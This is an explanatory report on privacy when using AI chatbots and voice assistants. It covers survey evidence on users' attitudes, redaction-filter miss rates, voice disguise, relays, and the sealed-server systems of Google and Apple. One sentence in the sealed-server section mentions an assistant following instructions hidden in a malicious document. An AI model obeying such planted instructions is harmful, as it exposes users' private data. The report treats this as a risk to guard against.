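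The worried half and the half who use AI could in principle be different people. Pew's figures show that they can't all be. According to The Next Web (2026), 71% of Americans in Pew's surveys thought AI would make personal data less secure, and 49% used chatbots. Even with the smallest possible overlap, 20% of adults would be in both groups, which is about two-fifths of all chatbot users. (Pew may have asked the two questions at different times, so this is only approximate.)

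*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users. Most used ChatGPT at least weekly, yet on average they agreed that they had privacy concerns about their conversations and disagreed that these would remain private. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Karnam and colleagues studied donated chat histories, which are better evidence than surveys because they record what people actually typed, and found that people disclosed more over time.

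Researchers often call this gap between worry and behavior the "privacy paradox". Some of the gap may come from how the questions are worded, since somebody can worry about AI and privacy in general but see no harm in asking about one test result. Kwesi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Baruh and colleagues, which found no significant difference between what people intended to do about privacy and what they did. It covered online services and social networks and appeared years before ChatGPT, so it only indirectly supports relying on people's stated intentions about AI assistants.

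### A trade, resignation or ignorance?

If people accept the privacy trade-off, they should keep using these services after learning what happens to their data, but hold back when the risks are greater. The interviews about reproductive health fit this pattern well. Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot such questions, mostly because they didn't see the topics as risky. Many felt differently about abortion. In states that ban it, six of the nine participants avoided asking a chatbot about it because of the legal risk, and only two had asked or would ask. In the other states, five would ask and four wouldn't. One participant who faced no legal danger still didn't want to create a record that a court could demand.

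These numbers are very small, but people who were indifferent to privacy wouldn't have drawn the line so precisely. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes similar behavior in a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Many participants underestimated how much the bots could access, but even those who knew a lot about this access typically kept using the bots because they were useful.

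If ignorance explains people's behavior, they should act differently once they know more. Many could learn more, since few know about the training opt-out. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more aware of data collection tended to see more risk in it. One interviewee had never thought of access to past orders as a risk because they had never considered that an assistant might need it. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training on their conversations. But uncomfortable users don't necessarily leave, and DuckDuckGo, which wants people to switch, has reason to treat discomfort as a sign that they will.

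Evidence is mixed on whether people with more technical knowledge are more careful about privacy. In the reproductive health interviews, the only two participants who considered every such topic too sensitive for a chatbot both had technical backgrounds, and they also took the strongest precautions. One had made a separate account and used a private browser window and a VPN, which hides the user's internet address, to ask about period cramps. But in the much larger British survey, people who rated themselves as good with technology weren't significantly more likely to remove sensitive details. People who were more concerned about privacy were significantly more likely to remove such details at work.

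Resigned users worry about privacy but don't bother with protections because they expect them all to fail. Kwesi and colleagues found this attitude in 59 of their 354 participants (16.7%), one of whom wrote that "protection is just a word, not a guarantee". The researchers counted only people who expressed this in their written answers, so the real share may be higher. They also surveyed only regular users, which excludes anyone who had given up on both privacy and chatbots.

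Most people don't seem resigned in this full sense. Although 15 of the 18 people in the reproductive health interviews thought the company would keep a copy of a deleted chat, 14 had deleted conversations or would in future. Some were embarrassed by the chats and wanted them out of sight, which deleting them achieves even if the company keeps a copy.

Most users seem to be trading some privacy for a useful service rather than resigning themselves to losing it, but they are poorly informed about what they are giving up. It is unclear how much their behavior would change if they knew more. Researchers could test this by explaining a provider's actual terms to a randomly chosen half of a group of users, then comparing what both halves typed, said and uploaded over the following months. The studies described here mostly asked people what they thought or remembered, often through sites that pay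 people to take surveys, and people who are very careful with their data are less likely to join those sites.

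## Ways to send less or to keep the provider from reading it

Privacy settings mostly limit what a provider does with words it already has. Other methods keep the words, the voice or the user's identity from reaching the provider in readable form. None of them protects against everyone, and the most thorough ones reduce speed or quality to some degree.

### Running the software on your own device

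If speech recognition and the language model both run on a phone or home computer, no provider receives anything. Speech recognition is easier to run locally than the language model. Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI first released for public download in 2022, comes in sizes from 39 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. In OpenAI's tests on clear audiobook recordings, the smallest English version got about 6% of words wrong and the largest about 3%. The gap is wider on noisy recordings. Local recognition also avoids the round trip to a server, so on a recent phone it needn't be slower than cloud recognition.

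A user can also transcribe speech locally and send only the text to a cloud model. The transcript leaves out vocal cues, which Xu and colleagues count as a drawback, but this would protect the woman with the hospital letter.

On Apple devices, the Siri settings and the keyboard settings each show whether the device processes speech itself. Even when it does, under Apple's terms of February 2026, Siri may send Apple the names of contacts, relationships such as "my dad", and the names people have given to faces in their photos. Other apps that use Apple's speech recognition may also send audio to Apple, though users can block this for each app.

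Language models are harder to run locally because their parameters have to fit in memory. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, a 4-billion-parameter model takes up 2 GB. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, needs a device with at least 8 GB, partly because so much of it runs locally, according to Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first*. The largest model behind the new Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, The Next Web reports. At four bits per parameter, it would need 600 GB.

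Local models can also be slow. In a simple design, the phone reads every parameter from memory for each token it generates. A phone that reads 60 GB a second can generate at most 30 tokens a second with a 2 GB model, so a 300-token answer takes at least ten seconds. With a 15 GB model on a computer with the same memory speed, the answer would take at least 75 seconds.

A small model can probably find the appointment date in the hospital letter or put a paragraph into plainer language, but it is more likely than a large one to misread an unusual genetic result. A wrong explanation could do the woman more harm than a stored chat. Some apps also switch to the cloud for difficult requests. She can check for this by turning off her phone's internet connection. If the feature stops working, it probably depends on a server.

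### Removing names and numbers first

Redaction software finds personal details in a text and replaces them with labels. Older programs look for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model the company runs on chats before contractors read them, also considers the surrounding words. OpenAI has released a version that runs on a laptop or in a web browser, so a user or app developer can redact text before sending it.

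According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the filter reads the text in one pass and gives every token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means "not personal". The other 32 cover eight categories of personal detail: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, middle and end of a detail and for a detail that is one token long. A second step chooses the most likely valid sequence of labels, so that a name can't end without having begun. Other software then replaces the marked words.

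How much the filter misses depends heavily on the text:

| Test | Personal information missed |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark, artificial text in six languages | 2.0% |
| Artificial medical and legal questions | 20.5% |
| The same questions, after extra training on similar ones | 4.0% |
| Phone numbers introduced by a phrase such as "my number is" | 8.1% |
| Phone numbers with no surrounding text | 68.2% |
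| Details with digits spelled out as words | 32.6% |

The last row matters for voice, because a speech recognizer may write a dictated phone number as words.

Even a filter with a low miss rate can leave identifying details in a document. If the hospital letter contains 20 such details and the filter misses each one independently, a 2% miss rate gives a 33% chance that at least one gets through. At 4% the chance is 56%, and at 20.5% it is 99%. In practice misses are not independent, since a filter that fails to recognize an unusual surname may miss it every time, but the woman would still be wise to read the filtered letter before sending it.

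A perfect run wouldn't make the letter anonymous either. The redacted version might read:

> NAME, born DATE, patient number NUMBER, attended the genetics clinic. Her mother has the same illness. She teaches at a primary school and asked for an appointment outside term time.

OpenAI trained the filter to focus on identifiers and often to leave context that isn't strongly tied to a person. The mother's illness, the clinic and the job would probably remain, so someone who knows the woman could still identify her from them together. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymization tool.

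Some personal details affect the answer, so removing more of them can make it worse. For example, the normal range for a test result can depend on age, so the explanation may be worse without the date of birth. Writing "a woman in her forties" gives the model an approximate age without the exact date. The filter also removes some things it shouldn't. In the medical and legal test, only 41% of what it marked counted as personal, partly because the test counted only details about the person asking the question.

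Redaction software that works on text doesn't change the page images in a PDF. If the woman redacts the text but uploads the original file, the provider still gets her name. Pasting the redacted text into the chat avoids this.

### Changing the voice

Some tasks, such as correcting pronunciation, require the audio itself. For these, software can disguise the speaker's voice before the recording leaves the device. A typical system separates the speech into its sounds, its intonation and a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. It replaces those numbers with ones for an invented speaker and synthesizes the speech again. Raising the pitch alone protects the speaker much less, because an attacker can estimate the change and reverse it.

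The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of research competitions, tests systems that disguise a speaker's voice against an attacker who tries to tell whether two recordings come from the same person. The attacker knows the method and can train on altered speech. Researchers measure the attacker's equal error rate, which is the error rate when wrong matches and missed matches are equally common. Random guessing gives 50%.

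In the 2024 challenge, the attacker's error rate was about 5% on the original recordings and about 34% on recordings disguised by the strongest system that the organizers supplied for comparison. A speech recognizer got about 4% of the words wrong in the disguised recordings, up from about 2% in the originals. Most words were therefore still recognizable, but an attacker could still do noticeably better than guessing, and would probably improve with several recordings of the same person.

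With the same system, the accuracy of software that guessed which of four emotions a speaker was expressing fell from about 71% to 38%. The organizers treated this as a loss because they wanted systems to preserve emotion, but a person dictating a message about a test result might prefer that their emotions be harder to detect.

Altering the voice does not hide what the person says. "Message my brother Daniel that my results are back" still reveals the brother's name. If the model needs only the words, transcribing them on the device is safer because a transcript contains no voice.

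### Hiding who is asking

A relay is a server that passes a user's request to the provider, so the request doesn't come directly from the user's internet address. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai offers one for several companies' models. The provider still receives the question, which it needs in order to answer.

According to DuckDuckGo's *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?*, both features send speech to OpenAI. Voice chat streams the microphone audio through a relay, and DuckDuckGo says it can't decrypt that audio. With dictation, the browser records for up to five minutes and then sends the file through DuckDuckGo's server. OpenAI returns the text, which the user can correct before sending it to their chosen model. A dictated question can therefore go to two AI companies, one for the recording and one for the text.

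The relay doesn't alter the voice. DuckDuckGo warns that a person's voice could in theory identify them, and relies on a contract that lets OpenAI use the audio only to provide the service. DuckDuckGo also says that neither company keeps the audio after the session. Users can't see the contract or check that OpenAI follows it, and agreements like it can have exceptions, such as for suspected abuse. But both companies have a lot to lose by breaking it, and users get terms they could hardly negotiate themselves.

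A relay helps most with questions that don't identify the person asking. If the woman asks through a relay what a particular gene does, OpenAI has no account or internet address to connect with the question. If she pastes in the whole letter, the relay does very little to hide her identity, because her name is at the top. A relay therefore works well with redaction, which removes the names from the text.

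### Sealed servers

A model in the cloud normally works on readable text, which the company running the server could copy. Confidential computing tries to prevent this. The server's processor encrypts the memory the software uses, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The user's device sends data only after it has evidence that the server is running approved software.

That evidence comes from "remote attestation". When the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that would be completely different if even one character of the program changed. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that outsiders can't extract. A device, or another server acting for it, can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

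#### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and an outside review by the security company NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain what happens to a request:

1. The phone proves to one Google server that it is a genuine device and hasn't made too many requests. The server signs a token without seeing its contents, a little like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper, so Google can't later connect the token with the phone.
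2. The phone sends the encrypted request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request.
3. The request reaches a sealed entry server at Google. A separate key store decrypts messages for this server only if the server has a pass from Borg Prime, the system that manages Google's computing jobs. Borg Prime issues the pass after checking the server's fingerprint.
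4. Sealed servers forward the request to Google's AI chips, where the model writes the reply. Another sealed server checks the reply against Google's policies.
5. The phone receives the reply, and the servers discard the user's data when the session ends.

The phone therefore relies on Google's own gatekeepers. Google publishes the fingerprints of the server software in a public ledger. These could show that a program has changed, but not what it does. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

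Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the review, which Google commissioned. They concluded that the system gives strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still extract users' data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false pass to a modified server that secretly makes copies. Anderson and colleagues considered this unavoidable because Google builds the chips that process the readable text. They knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out.

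They also found smaller weaknesses. An attacker might identify a user by comparing the timing of traffic at different points, though they rated this as hard to exploit. Google replied that having many simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. The system also did not pad messages, so an eavesdropper could see the length of each request and reply, as in the *Whisper Leak* attack.

The reviewers didn't examine the phone apps or the underlying AMD-based platform. To test whether crashes leaked data, they watched a screen-share in which Google's staff crashed the programs. They also had to accept Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

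#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, at first only on servers with its own chips. Apple records the fingerprints of its server software in a public log, and an iPhone sends private requests only to servers running software whose fingerprint is in the log. Apple also publishes the software, so researchers can study what each fingerprint identifies. This gives outsiders more to check than Google offered in 2025.

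Apple hired an auditor, EY (2026), to examine how it sets up and certifies these servers. EY concluded that the controls worked between May 2025 and April 2026. EY didn't assess the AI services themselves, and the audit ended before Apple made its biggest change to the system.

That change came in June 2026, when Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it still controls all the software and that its devices trust only software it has approved. It also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine it uses. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, it requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest or hacked supplier isn't enough to expose data.

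Apple added these protections gradually over the summer, so early requests may not have had all of them. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, and an updated security guide was due later in 2026.

#### Which requests are sealed

"Siri" and "Gemini" are each the name of several services with different protections:

| Request | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Simple requests to the new Siri | The user's device |
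| Harder requests to the new Siri | Sealed servers with Apple's chips |
| The most demanding ones, such as tasks across several apps | Sealed servers at Google, running Apple's software |
| Questions that Siri passes to ChatGPT | OpenAI, outside Apple's sealed system |
| Some Pixel phone features, such as the suggestions Google calls Magic Cue | Google's sealed servers |
| Ordinary chats in the Gemini app | Google's ordinary servers |

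The last row follows from Google's privacy notice. Google's reviewers read some Gemini chats, so those chats can't be in a system that nobody at Google can look into.

Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said in June that Private Cloud Compute doesn't store requests and that Apple can't access them, according to *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. Apple's executives also said that the new Siri doesn't use the Gemini app or the servers that run models for Google's own customers. These promises don't cover every Siri request. Apple's terms of February 2026, which predate the new Siri, let it keep ordinary Siri transcripts for up to two years, and older devices can't use Private Cloud Compute.

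Some Apple apps now ask permission before they send data to Google's data centers. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) found the popup in the drawing app Freeform and in Apple's office apps, where it appears when users generate shapes. Users can also check which requests have left their device. The "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" in Apple's privacy settings lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions such as ChatGPT, and Pixel phones have a similar network log. Both show that a request was sent but not what the server did with it.

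Sealed servers protect users from the people who run them, but not from what the assistant does. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that the new Siri needs deep access to personal data to carry out tasks across apps. If it sends the woman's test result to the wrong contact, or follows instructions hidden in a malicious document, the server's encryption doesn't help her.

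### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a provider could answer a question without being able to read it. With fully homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. With multi-party computation, several companies each process a scrambled part of the question and could reconstruct it only by colluding.

Both methods can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation, and according to Anderson and colleagues, the best methods are many orders of magnitude too inefficient for it. If a method were 10,000 times slower, a five-second answer would take about 14 hours. For now, a user who wants a large model's help has to let some company's hardware process readable text.

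### What a user can do

These steps are in rough order of how much they help:

1. **Leave out what the question doesn't need.** The woman could type the one finding she doesn't understand, with her approximate age, instead of uploading the letter. This works against reviewers, hackers and courts alike.
2. **Use the device where it is good enough.** Local dictation keeps her voice from the provider even if the text then goes to a cloud chatbot. On a smart speaker that always uses the cloud, switching off the microphone during private conversations prevents accidental recordings.
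3. **Choose a sealed service or a relay for the rest.** A sealed service is better for a letter that names her, and a relay is enough for a general question.
4. **Change the settings before sending anything sensitive.** Turning off training and voice sharing, or using a temporary chat, limits what happens to content that the provider does receive.
5. **Delete uploaded files and old chats.** This comes last because it can't undo a leak or a finished training run.

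### What an app developer can do

A developer can protect all of an app's users at once, including those who never open the settings:

1. **Send less.** The app can transcribe speech on the phone, remove comments and other hidden data from files, and send only the pages that a question concerns.
2. **Turn off storage that the app doesn't need.** For example, it can attach letters directly to requests and set an expiry date for any file it has to store.
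3. **Check every company in the chain.** Blumenfeld (2026), in *How we handle Zero Data Retention (ZDR) in LiveKit*, notes that some of the companies behind a voice app don't store content by default, while others require an application, a paid plan or a particular setting. LiveKit, which connects voice apps to model providers, says it arranges this for its customers. But its optional debugging feature keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, so a programmer looking for a fault could start storing patients' voices.
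4. **Redact, and measure what gets through.** A developer who handles medical letters could train a filter on similar text, as OpenAI did to cut its miss rate from 20.5% to 4%, and have people check a sample of artificial letters before relying on it.
5. **Make deletion complete.** The app's delete button should also remove everything the app has stored with the provider.
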